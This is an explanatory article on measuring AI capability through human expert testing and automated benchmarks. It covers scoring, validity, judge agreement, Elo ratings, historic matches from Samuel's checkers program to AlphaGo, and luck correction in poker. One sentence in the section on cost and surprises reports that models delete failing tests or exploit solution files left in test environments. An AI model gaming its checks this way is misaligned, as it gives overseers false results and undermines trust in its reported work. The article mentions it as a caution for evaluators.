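# Human expert testing versus automated benchmarks for measuring AI capability

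## What are the two ways of measuring what an AI system can do?

Researchers find out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do by giving it tasks and recording how it performs. There are two main ways to do this. In the first, people play against the system, do the same work for comparison or grade what it produces. In the second, researchers run the system through a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which a computer program usually applies. Chess and Go programs became famous through matches with champions. Companies mostly publish benchmark scores for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

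### A benchmark from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model can write simple programs. The researcher writes ten problems, called items. One item, taken from Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, is to write a function that returns the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. The researcher also writes an answer key for each item, in this case a list of inputs and their correct outputs. For the inputs 15 and 20, the correct output is 5. The model writes a function for each item. A scoring program then runs each function on the inputs in the key and counts the item as solved only if every output matches. If the model solves five of the ten items, its score is 50%.

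That number depends on small choices, such as how many checks each item has and how many attempts the model gets. A function that returned 5 for every pair of numbers would pass the single check above, so benchmark authors write several checks per item. In HumanEval, a set of programming problems from OpenAI, one item is a function that detects whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance, and its key has seven test cases. HumanEval's score, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes all the tests, so a model's pass@10 is normally higher than its pass@1.

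A person also has to make the inference from "solved five of these ten items" to "can write simple programs". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the key.

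### Four roles for people

People can take part in a test as opponents, performers, judges or authors. An opponent plays against the system under the rules of a game, as Garry Kasparov did against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. A performer does the same task as the system separately, which provides a human baseline for comparison. A judge grades finished work or picks the better of two pieces. An author writes the test items and the answer key.

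A single study can use experts in several of these roles. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of office work in 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own jobs. Each task came with a finished piece of work by a professional. Other experts from the same occupation then compared the models' work with the human work.

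An older classification, from Hernández-Orallo's *AI Evaluation* (2014), divides the methods differently, into "human discrimination" (assessment by people or against them), problem benchmarks, and "peer confrontation", in which systems play matches and each result is relative to the other participants. The first category combines people who judge a system with people whose performance it is compared against. These roles are worth separating because they introduce errors for different reasons. A comparison with human performance depends on whom the researchers recruited and how hard those people tried, while a judgment depends on what the judge is able to notice.

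*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) describes human performance as often the primary yardstick for AI, citing examples from language tests to Go and StarCraft. But Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found a comparison with a human baseline in 32.4% of them.

Human authors are harder to do without. In the same review, 43.3% of benchmarks contained new items handwritten by their creators, 42.6% reused items from earlier benchmarks, 38.2% drew on human exams and other existing material, and 31.2% included items generated by language models. The shares overlap because most benchmarks mix sources. Even when a model writes the questions, people decide what the test covers and which answers count as correct. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) argues that, for automated benchmarks in general, people choose the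 tasks, data and metrics before any program runs.

Human testing and automated benchmarks differ in degree, and much of the difference is in when people make their judgments. Huyen gives the example of fraud detection. Analysts could review every prediction a model makes about a transaction, or they could label a set of transactions once and have a program compare any number of models with those "prerecorded judgments". Both methods use the same expertise, but the second stores it in the labels. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and government bodies, defines automated evaluation as evaluation in which no person directly judges whether each item is correct at the time of scoring.

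Many tests combine elements of both methods. Experts may write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for each level of quality, which a person or an AI judge (a language model that grades other models' output) then applies. GDPval has fixed tasks like any benchmark, but its main results come from human graders. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score and 13.0% used human ratings. Only 1.8% used human ratings alone.

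### Validity, reliability and ground truth

Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a dog that sits a written intelligence test. The dog scores zero because it cannot read, so the score does not show how intelligent it is, even if the test works well for people. Validity therefore depends on both the test and the kind of subject taking it, and an exam that is valid for humans may not be valid for a language model.

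*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists several kinds of evidence that a test is valid: it covers the whole ability, its scores go together with some outside sign of that ability, and they correlate with related measures but not with unrelated ones. A test can easily fail to cover the whole ability. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition. Because AIME bans calculators, its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score is poor evidence that a system can solve problems with larger numbers. Burden puts most weight on prediction, since people test a system to know how it will do afterwards. If a chess program beat the world champion and then lost to an amateur, it would be doubtful that the program was good at chess, despite its impressive first result.

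Reliability is the degree to which a repeated measurement gives the same result. A benchmark on which one unchanged model scores 50% in the morning and 70% in the afternoon has low reliability. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so evaluators often run several trials of each item. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A reliable benchmark can still lack validity, because it can give the same misleading score every time.

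Ground truth is whether an answer is actually right, which can differ from what an answer key or a judge has recorded. The greatest common divisor of 15 and 20 is 5, so if a typing error puts 10 in the key, the scoring program will reject a correct function. Some qualities of a slide deck or a legal memo have a ground truth, such as whether the sums add up. Others, such as whether the tone suits the client, depend almost entirely on the opinion of people who know the work.

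### Blind comparison and agreement between judges

In a blind comparison, the judge does not know who made what. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, an expert in GDPval sees the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the model and one by a human professional, and the result is a win, tie or loss for the model. Without blinding, a judge's opinion of AI could decide the verdict, so *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025) recommends blinding and randomisation. Removing the labels may not be enough. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues left the style of the work unchanged, and they acknowledge that experts could sometimes have guessed its origin because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

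Inter-rater agreement is how often two judges of the same work reach the same verdict. Two editors who prefer the same headline in eight out of ten pairs agree 80% of the time. GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time. How to interpret that figure depends on how many verdicts they could choose from and how the researchers counted ties.

An agreement rate of 71% is more impressive when judges have three possible verdicts than when they have two. With two verdicts, judges who chose at random would agree half the time, so 71% covers 42% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. With three verdicts (win, tie and loss) and credit only for identical ones, they would agree a third of the time, so 71% would cover over 56% of the distance.

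GDPval's experts had three verdicts, but Patwardhan and colleagues did not count only identical ones. They scored a loss for the model as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 1, and defined the agreement between two judges as

agreement = 1 − |first judge's score − second judge's score|

so that a tie against a win counts as half an agreement. Two judges who chose at random would produce nine equally likely pairs of verdicts. Three pairs are identical and count 1, four set a tie against a win or a loss and count 0.5, and two are opposites and count 0. The average is 5/9, or about 56%. Measured from there, 71% covers only about 35% of the distance to perfect agreement. Nor is it the share of identical verdicts, which could lie anywhere between 42% (if every disagreement involved a tie) and 71% (if none did). All these chance levels assume that a random judge uses each verdict equally often; if ties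 are rare, chance agreement falls back towards 50%.

### Elo ratings

Where the evidence consists of games or pairwise comparisons, evaluators often turn it into an Elo rating. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, devised the system for chess players. The difference between two ratings predicts the score that one player should expect against the other, with a win worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0:

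expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

When two players have equal ratings, the exponent is 0, and 10 to the power 0 is 1, so each has an expected score of 1/2, or 50%. For a player rated 100 points above the opponent, the exponent is −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, so the expected score is 1/1.56, or 64%. With a 400-point lead, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is 1/1.1, or 91%, which leaves 9% for the weaker player. The expected score differs from the chance of winning because a draw counts as half a point. A 64% score over 100 games could be 64 wins and 36 losses, or 28 wins and 72 draws.

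The formula models results fairly well. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses a printed table with expected scores of 50%, 64% and 92% for the same three gaps. An older handbook text, FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, describes the formula as a close approximation to its tables. Real results differ a little. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reports that the favourites scored 88.2% in 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points. After each game, the federation subtracts the player's expected score from the actual one and multiplies the difference by 10, 20 or 40, depending mainly on the player's experience, age and rating, to get the change in rating. A surprise win therefore raises a player's rating much more than an expected win does.

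A rating is meaningful only within the pool of players whose results were used to compute it. FIDE's regulations call the scale arbitrary, and adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction. AI leaderboards set their scales in similar ways. In a ranking based on GDPval's tasks, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 and rates the other models relative to it. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reports chess ratings for language models that play only one another. On Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, Anthropic's best model had a rating of 1,503 in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That rating is not comparable to a chess player's rating of 1,503, but differences between ratings within Arena are informative. The top four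 companies were within 25 points of one another, and a 25-point gap corresponds to an expected score of about 54% for the higher-rated model.

### Cost, speed and surprises

The largest practical difference between the methods is expert time. In GDPval, an expert took 109 minutes on average to review a model's work on a task for the first time, at a cost of $86 in wages, while a professional needed 404 minutes and $361 to do the task. Each model's results come from nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or roughly 3,600 hours and $170,000 per model at the first-review rate, though graders who had already seen a task would have needed less time. A program can score a new model against an existing answer key for little more than the price of computing. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, says that automated benchmarks may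 be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but that they cannot meet every objective.

Automated benchmarks handle unforeseen behaviour badly. Garcia and colleagues, who work on medical devices at the US Food and Drug Administration, note that an expert can judge whether an error in a model's output would change a patient's treatment. A scoring program registers only what its author anticipated. It can also accept work that no person would, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns of models that delete failing tests or find solution files left in the testing environment. The network advises reading transcripts of the runs and checking automated scores against human judgments on a sample.

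| | Benchmark scored by a program | Testing with people |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Mostly in writing and checking the items; further runs cost computing time | Wages or fees for each new round of games or grading |
| Speed | Fast, with many items at once | Slow; nearly two hours for a first review in GDPval |
| Repeatability | The same answers get the same marks, but a model's answers can vary | Judges differ from one another; opponents learn and tire |
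| Openness to unexpected behaviour | Low, unless someone reads the transcripts | High; a judge can notice a fault that nobody listed, and an opponent can try something new |
| What it needs to give a right answer | A correct key and representative items, neither too easy to separate the best systems (saturation) nor already in their training data (contamination) | Judges who can recognise good work, or opponents and performers of known skill who try their best; enough games or comparisons |

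## What did matches against human champions show?

The best-known tests of AI against people are board game matches. A match needs no judge because the rules determine who won. The score only measures how one version of a program did against one opponent under one set of conditions, but the public often concludes from it that computers have overtaken humans at the game.

Four programs played the matches that people cite most: Arthur Samuel's checkers program, Chinook (also checkers), Deep Blue (chess) and AlphaGo (Go).

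| Year | Program | Opponent | Program's wins | Draws | Program's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Samuel's program | Robert Nealey | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1963 | Samuel's program | Robert Nealey, by post | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 1966 | Samuel's program | Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury (accounts differ) | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1992 | Chinook | Marion Tinsley | 2 | 33 | 4 |
| 1994 | Chinook | Marion Tinsley (unfinished) | 0 | 6 | 0 |
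| 1996 | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, formal games | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, informal games | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | 4 | 0 | 1 |

### Samuel's checkers program and Robert Nealey

Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, began work in the 1950s on a checkers program that could improve with experience. In 1961 the editors of *Computers and Thought*, the first collection of AI research papers, asked him for a paper with an appendix on the program's best game. Samuel wanted a strong opponent and chose Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut. The program beat Nealey in a game in 1962, and the win became a major news story.

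IBM's *Research News* described Nealey as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. Jonathan Schaeffer, the Canadian computer scientist who later led the work on Chinook, disputes this in his 1997 book, in a passage reproduced in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. He writes that Nealey did not win the state title until 1966, four years after the game, and that no recognised master had ever won it. Nealey also did not play in the US championship or the other leading events, and seems to have earned his reputation by beating local players. Schaeffer had a stake in the question, since he had spent years trying to persuade people that checkers was still worth studying. But the moves survive, so anyone can check his analysis of the game.

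Nealey's 16th move decided the game. In checkers, a piece that reaches the far side of the board becomes a king, which can also move backwards, so good players keep some pieces on their own back row to block the way. Nealey moved his last back-row piece away and let the program make a king. According to Chinook's analysis, the game was a draw until that point, and searching eleven single moves ahead is enough to find the forced loss.

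The program later made a serious mistake of its own. At move 25 it weakened its back row and gave Nealey a chance to draw, which he missed. Samuel, the program's author, praised the move in his notes as a masterstroke that made the win certain, and Nealey wrote that the machine had played the ending perfectly. Neither man could tell how well the program had played. A much stronger program revealed the errors some thirty years later.

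Nealey won the rematch, which was played by post over more than five months, with one win and five draws. Schaeffer reports that in 1966 the program also played four games each against the world champion, Walter Hellman, and his challenger, Derek Oldbury, and lost all eight. IBM, a sponsor of their title match, had made the games a condition of its support.

Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) gives a slightly different record. According to a footnote, Hellman played the program in 1965, winning four games by post and drawing one hurried game across the board. The footnote does not mention Oldbury. The two accounts may describe separate occasions, or one of them may be wrong about the date and the draw. In both, the program was no match for the world champion. Samuel adds that the Pacific Coast champion, K. D. Hanson, had recently beaten it twice,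 and acknowledges that it could not outplay masters.

The public continued to believe that computers had conquered checkers despite all of these losses. Schaeffer collected examples from 1970s magazines that called computers unbeatable at the game. Researchers mostly moved on to chess and neglected checkers for more than 25 years. In 1992 Schaeffer asked a member of Canada's main science funding council why it had rejected his application for a checkers project the year before. The member's answer began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

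*Solving the Game of Checkers* (1997) distinguishes three senses in which a game can be solved. Checkers was solved "publicly" once people believed that Samuel's program had solved it. A game is solved practically when a program plays better than any person, and provably when someone has worked out the result of perfect play. The program's game against Nealey was not evidence that checkers had been solved practically or provably. It was a single game against an opponent whose strength nobody had checked, and it was played to supply a good example for a book.

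### Chinook and Marion Tinsley

Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta began work on Chinook in 1989. Its main opponent, the reigning world champion Marion Tinsley, had lost only five games since 1950. Chinook finished second to him in the 1990 US championship without losing a game, which earned it the right to challenge for the world title. The American and English federations refused to let a computer compete for the title. Tinsley resigned it and agreed to play Chinook anyway, and the federations then created a separate championship for the best human against the best computer.

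Tinsley beat Chinook in London in 1992, winning four games and losing two, with 33 draws. If a draw counts as half a point, he scored 20.5 out of 39, or 52.6%, which corresponds to a lead of only about 18 Elo points. Strong checkers players draw so often that the two finished close together even after 39 games.

The games were more useful for finding Chinook's faults. Three of its four losses came from mistakes in the opening, and the fourth was a forfeit in a drawn position. The team acquired a large database of opening moves from Martin Bryant, the author of another checkers program, and spent months checking it with Chinook's search. They corrected several hundred positions, most of them cases where published analysis had missed a saving draw. By 1994 Chinook had twelve times as much opening knowledge, as well as a faster computer and better endgame data.

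The team also hid these improvements. In public games before the rematch, they switched off the new opening moves they had prepared as surprises and made the program pause before playing moves it already had in memory. They persuaded Oldbury, who had lost a test match to Chinook that April, to keep the score secret. Before each of the two matches with Tinsley, they changed how the program evaluated positions so that its style would differ from the games he had studied. Tinsley said before the rematch that he had worked out Chinook's weaknesses, but he had mostly studied a different version of the program from the one he would play.

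The rematch between Tinsley and Chinook, in Boston in August 1994, began with six draws. Only the second game had real winning chances, after Tinsley made an early mistake, but he found the one line that saved him. After the sixth game, he withdrew because of his health and gave up the title. Doctors diagnosed cancer a few days later, and he died the following April. Chinook became champion by forfeit, but its developers acknowledged that the match had not settled whether it was better than Tinsley.

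Better evidence of Chinook's strength came from less famous games. In 1994 and 1995 it played 152 games against masters and grandmasters and 44 against commercial programs, and lost one. In 1992 it had lost seven out of 99. The American federation rated it 2712, 80 points ahead of the best active human, Ron King, which corresponds to an expected score of about 61% against him. These results make a good case that Chinook was the strongest player in the world after Tinsley's death, but they cannot show how he would have done in the rest of the 1994 match.

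In 2007 Schaeffer's team proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. *Solving the Game of Checkers* puts the number of possible positions at about 5 × 10^20, far too many to examine one by one. Starting from the simplest endings, the team built databases with the correct result of every position that had only a few pieces left. They then searched forward from the start of the game until the lines of play reached positions in the databases. To prove that Black can always draw, a program has to consider every possible White move but needs only one good reply to each. The same holds with the colours reversed, so the proof can leave out most positions.

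No match could have established that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw. If Chinook and Tinsley had drawn a thousand games, both might still have been overlooking the same winning move. The endgame databases later showed that grandmasters had misjudged some endings. At the 1994 US championship, officials used Chinook's database to decide an unfinished game that Tinsley was trying to win, and the correct result was a draw.

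The proof does not measure how well a player does against people. Chinook won three games against Oldbury in 1994, each after it had already announced a draw. It looked for the moves that kept the draw but made Oldbury's task hardest, and each time Oldbury eventually made a mistake. A player who only avoided losing mistakes would be unbeatable but might win far fewer games.

### Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov

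IBM's chess computer Deep Blue first played Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the opening game, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion under tournament conditions. Kasparov then adapted to its play and won the match 4–2. Deep Blue won the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3.5–2.5, although most experts had expected Kasparov to score at least four of the six points.

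The machine had changed a great deal between the matches, partly because of another grandmaster, Joel Benjamin. Before the 1996 match, Benjamin had beaten a smaller version called Deep Blue Jr. by two games to none. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who developed the machine, recall in *Deep Blue* that this result did much to convince them to take him on as a consultant. He worked full time on the project from August 1996, testing the program and developing its chess knowledge.

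Deep Blue chose its moves by searching millions of possible continuations per second and scoring the resulting positions. The scoring formula, called the evaluation function, combined thousands of features, such as the king's safety and the arrangement of the pawns. After 1996, Campbell and colleagues decided that the search was good enough and spent most of their time on the evaluation. They increased the number of features from about 6,400 to more than 8,000. Some additions corrected specific faults that appeared in the games with Kasparov or in test games against Benjamin.

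Benjamin's work was also a human test of the system, and probably a more informative one for the developers than the match. The 1997 result gave them one score, whereas a grandmaster who played the program for months could tell them which kinds of position it misjudged and then check whether a change had helped.

In the rematch, Kasparov won the first game and lost the second, and the next three were draws. Schaeffer and Plaat, in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, describe Deep Blue's play in game 2 as magnificent, but they also report that Kasparov resigned in a position he could have drawn. Analysts on the internet soon found that he could have given check indefinitely, a line just beyond the depth of Deep Blue's search. In game 6, Kasparov made a well-known opening mistake on his seventh move and resigned after 19 moves. Schaeffer and Plaat think he probably played two familiar moves in the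 wrong order. The deciding game is therefore weak evidence of how strong either player was at chess, although avoiding such lapses is part of winning a match.

Kasparov's complaints centred on game 2. He could not believe that a computer had chosen a subtle bishop move and then overlooked a draw, and he suggested that people might have intervened. Schaeffer and Plaat attribute both decisions to the program's search. It spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move instead of the usual three because deeper search kept lowering the value of its first choice. The reasons for the bishop move were within its search depth, but the draw was not. Kasparov asked for complete printouts of the computer's calculations and had not received them by the end of the month. IBM published the logs later.

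Kasparov also objected that IBM, his opponent, controlled the site, sponsored the match and paid the officials. Schaeffer and Plaat accept that this was a fair concern, though they don't doubt the officials' honesty, and they point out that he had not complained about the same arrangement when he won in 1996. Kasparov conceded that he had agreed to the conditions.

Preparation was also unequal. Kasparov's tournament games were public, but the full-size Deep Blue of 1996 had played only six games under tournament conditions, all against him, and IBM developed its successor in secret. Kasparov prepared for a typical chess computer, planning to use slow, closed positions and openings that he rarely played against people. By his own account, this worked only in game 1.

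Shortly after the match, Schaeffer and Plaat concluded that it did not yet show that a computer was better than the best human. They thought Kasparov had played better chess but wasted his chances. They also noted that Deep Blue had not faced the other leading grandmasters, some of whose styles might have suited it less, and that IBM had paid for Deep Blue to play the champion without qualifying.

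Kasparov challenged IBM to a ten-game rematch, with an independent organiser and advance access to the logs of ten games that Deep Blue had played against someone else. These terms would have addressed most of the doubts about the May 1997 result, but IBM declined and retired the machine, so there were no further games from which to judge it. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz, running on a personal computer, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2, and chess programs have since become far stronger than any person. These later results support the broader conclusion that computers can beat the best human players, but they do not settle whether Deep Blue was better than Kasparov when they played.

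### AlphaGo and Fan Hui

Go was harder for computers because it has many more possible moves and no simple way to score a position. AlphaGo, from Google's AI company DeepMind, combined search with two neural networks: a policy network that proposed promising moves and a value network that estimated who was likely to win. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, a professional and three-time European champion, by five games to none. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) announced the result in January 2016.

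Fan and AlphaGo also played five informal games with much less time, and Fan won two of them. Both sides had agreed in advance that only the formal games would decide the match, so the 5–0 result was fair. But all ten games are relevant to estimating playing strength, and AlphaGo won 8–2 overall.

DeepMind used all ten games against Fan to calculate AlphaGo's Elo rating. The researchers ran a tournament between AlphaGo and other Go programs, added the games with Fan and set the scale so that Fan kept his existing rating of 2908. The version he had played, which ran on many machines at once, was rated 3140. This is close to the rating calculated from the games with Fan alone, since AlphaGo's score of 80% corresponds to a lead of 241 points, or a rating of 3149. AlphaGo's place on the human scale therefore depended on ten games against one person, although it had played hundreds of games against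 other programs.

Silver, Huang and colleagues also wrote that AlphaGo "plays at the level of the strongest human players", but their own rating of 3140 for the program did not support this. A commenter quoted on Good Judgment Open, a forecasting website, calculated that this rating would put AlphaGo at about 279th in the world, above Fan, who was 633rd.

### The forecast for Lee Sedol

DeepMind's next opponent was Lee Sedol of South Korea, the winner of 18 international titles. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a blog post written during the match, gives his place on the unofficial GoRatings list as fourth. The comment on Good Judgment Open put his rating at 3515, which was 375 points above AlphaGo's. The Elo formula then gives AlphaGo's expected score:

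expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((3515 − 3140) / 400)) = 1 / (1 + 8.66) ≈ 0.10

The match rules gave the second player 7.5 extra points, which rules out an ordinary tie, so a player's expected score in a game equals their chance of winning it. A player with a 10% chance of winning each game would win half a game out of five on average. If the games are independent, the chance of winning at least three of the five is below 1%.

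Experts who looked at the moves reached similar conclusions. Chris Maddison, one of AlphaGo's developers, said in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that the professional Go community had studied the October games and given the program a 5 to 10% chance in each game. According to the professional reviews summarised in SmartGo's *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, Fan had made mistakes that Lee was unlikely to make, and AlphaGo had also made mistakes. Schaeffer said in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* in January that he would bet on the human because AlphaGo lacked experience, though he thought it might catch up within a year or two. Lee at first expected to win all five games. On the eve of the match he was less sure of doing so, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*.

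AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, Hassabis (2016) reports that each player had two hours per game, then three 60-second periods, and that they played all five games even though AlphaGo had won the match after three. Lee won the fourth game after a brilliant 78th move and a mistake by AlphaGo in reply.

The forecast's arithmetic was correct, but AlphaGo's rating was out of date. AlphaGo had played Fan in October, and DeepMind had spent the next five months improving it. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues later described the changes in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The March version had larger networks, trained for longer, and ran on faster chips made for neural networks. Its value network learned from games the complete AlphaGo system had played against itself, rather than games between copies of the policy network alone, and DeepMind repeated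 this training several times.

The same paper rates the October version at 3,144, almost the same as the original 3,140, and the March version at 3,739. A gap of 595 points means the newer program should score about 97% against the older one. Replacing 3,140 with 3,739 in the formula raises AlphaGo's expected score against Lee from 10% to 78%, or 3.9 games out of five. This is close to the actual result, but it isn't independent confirmation, because DeepMind computed the new rating after the match and used the games with Lee to help set the scale. The calculation does show that an improvement of this size is enough to explain the failed prediction.

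The professionals' close study of the October games could not have corrected the error, because the program had changed since then. DeepMind's staff had better information from internal tests, which made them fairly confident, but their last measurement against a human was the match with Fan. Maddison told the University of Toronto that before the match with Lee, they did not know how strong AlphaGo had become compared with a player like him.

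Some outsiders allowed for progress. The forecaster who quoted the ratings on Good Judgment Open started from the formula's 10% and added five points because AlphaGo was more likely than Lee Sedol to improve before March. He then raised his forecast to 25% because the site's users as a group were at 55%. Hajin Lee, the secretary general of the International Go Federation, told Scientific American that she gave each side an even chance after hearing more about the program. Lee Sedol also expected AlphaGo to improve, but more slowly. In February he was confident about March but unsure whether he could still win a year later, according to Youkyung Lee's *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* (2016).

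After the match, Lee maintained that AlphaGo was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans" (Janjevic, 2016, *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*). This was a reasonable opinion of the program he had faced, since he had just won one of the last two games. By January 2017, DeepMind had replaced that program with a version that won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

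## How many games are enough, and can other programs replace human opponents?

The winner of a match may only have been luckier, not better. To judge whether luck could explain the result, a statistician assumes that the players are equally strong, so that each decisive game is like a coin toss, and calculates how often a given side would do at least as well as the actual winner.

In 1997 Deep Blue won two of its three decisive games against Kasparov. A player only as strong as Kasparov would do at least that well half the time, just as three coin tosses give two or more heads half the time. The match's three draws favour neither side, and the 1996 games cannot be added to the sample because IBM changed the machine between the two matches.

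AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol is only slightly stronger evidence. Five games have 32 possible sequences of results. A given player wins 4–1 in five of them and 5–0 in one, so a player equal to the opponent would do at least this well 19% of the time (6 in 32). Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. By that standard neither match was significant, although AlphaGo's 5–0 win over Fan Hui was (1 in 32, or 3%). A 4–1 score is compatible with a true winning chance anywhere from 28% to 99.5%, which means the winner could be anything from about 160 Elo points weaker than the opponent to about 920 points stronger.

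The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many games. If there are no draws, a player with a lead of 100 Elo points needs about 50 games before the expected score is significantly above 50%. With a lead of 10 points, the player needs about 4,600. In both cases, the actual score would still fall short of significance about half the time.

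The two famous results are convincing because of other evidence. Most of the evidence for chess came later, as ordinary computers began to beat champions, but some of the evidence for Go was available at the time. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), a review of DeepMind's work, reports that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games in a tournament against other Go programs. It also won 77%, 86% and 99% of its handicap games against Crazy Stone, Zen and Pachi, respectively. These results showed that AlphaGo was far better than other programs, but not that it was better than the best people. Stronger evidence of that came when its successor won 60 straight games against top professionals, which a player equal to its opponents would do about once in a billion billion attempts.

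### Luck in poker

Poker needs far more games, because a player can make every decision well and still lose to better cards. Researchers have mostly studied heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game in which each player has hidden cards, both share others, and either can bet any amount they have. Researchers measure results in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.

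In 2015 a program called Claudico played 80,000 hands of poker against four professionals over 13 days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin, but Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018) report in *AIVAT* that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. In January 2017 its successor, Libratus, played 120,000 hands against four specialists over 20 days and won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, report a significance of 99.98% for this result, meaning that chance alone would produce it about twice in 10,000 tries.

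Libratus's match had both a larger margin and more hands than Claudico's. Its significance level implies a standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an average, of about 40 thousandths of a big blind per hand. If Claudico's hands were equally noisy, its standard error over 80,000 hands would have been about 50 thousandths, so its loss of just over 90 thousandths per hand was less than two standard errors from zero. Brown and Sandholm's calculation treats the hands as independent and alike, which is only approximately true. For example, Libratus's strategy changed during the match because it computed responses overnight to the bet sizes its opponents had used most.

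One simple way to reduce the effect of luck is to play duplicate hands. The organisers deal the same cards at two tables, with the sides reversed. Suppose that at one table a professional holds two aces and the program two kings, and the program loses 20 big blinds. At the other table the program has the aces, a second professional has the kings, and the program wins 25. Overall, the program has gained 5 big blinds from the same two hands. Duplicate play cancels much of the luck of the deal, but not the luck in the betting, such as when a bluff runs into a strong hand. The combined result also doesn't show how the program did against each professional.

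### How AIVAT subtracts luck

AIVAT, the method that Burch and colleagues introduced, estimates how lucky a player was at each step of a hand and adjusts the result accordingly. It needs a value function, which estimates how many chips a position is worth. In simplified form, the calculation is

corrected result = chips won or lost + the sum of (average value before each chance event − value after it)

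Suppose one shared card is still to come, and it is equally likely to be good or bad for the player. The value function estimates the player's position at +10 chips after the good card and −2 after the bad one, an average of +4. The correction is therefore 4 − 10 = −6 if the good card comes and 4 − (−2) = +6 if the bad one does. These average zero, so over many hands the corrections do not favour either player.

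This remains true if the value function is wrong. If it had put the two positions at +7 and +3, the corrections would be −2 and +2, which also average zero. A poor value function removes less of the luck, but it does not bias the result. The evaluators only need to know the probability of each event, as they do with a shuffled deck.

An earlier method, MIVAT, made this correction only for the cards. AIVAT also makes it for the program's own decisions. Good poker players choose partly at random, for instance by bluffing only some of the time. The program's developers know the probabilities it uses, so they can correct for a lucky bluff as well as a lucky card.

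AIVAT also uses the fact that the opponent cannot see the program's cards, and so would have acted the same way if the program had held other cards and made the same bets. It therefore replaces the actual result with an average over all the hands the program could have held, weighted by how likely the program was to hold each one and bet that way. In an example Burch and colleagues give from Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker made for research, a player with a queen loses five chips to a king, and AIVAT also counts what the player would have won or lost with each of the other cards.

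Burch and colleagues applied AIVAT to their own program, DeepStack, which had played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals in late 2016. Counting chips gave DeepStack a win rate of 492 ± 220 thousandths of a big blind per hand. With AIVAT, the estimate was 486 ± 40.

They report that the method cut the standard deviation, the spread of results from hand to hand, by 85%. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of hands, so the same precision takes only 0.15² as many hands, or about 1/44. The two margins of error above imply a smaller reduction, to about 1/30. With a cruder value function, in games between programs, the standard deviation fell by 68%, which reduces the number of hands needed by about 90%.

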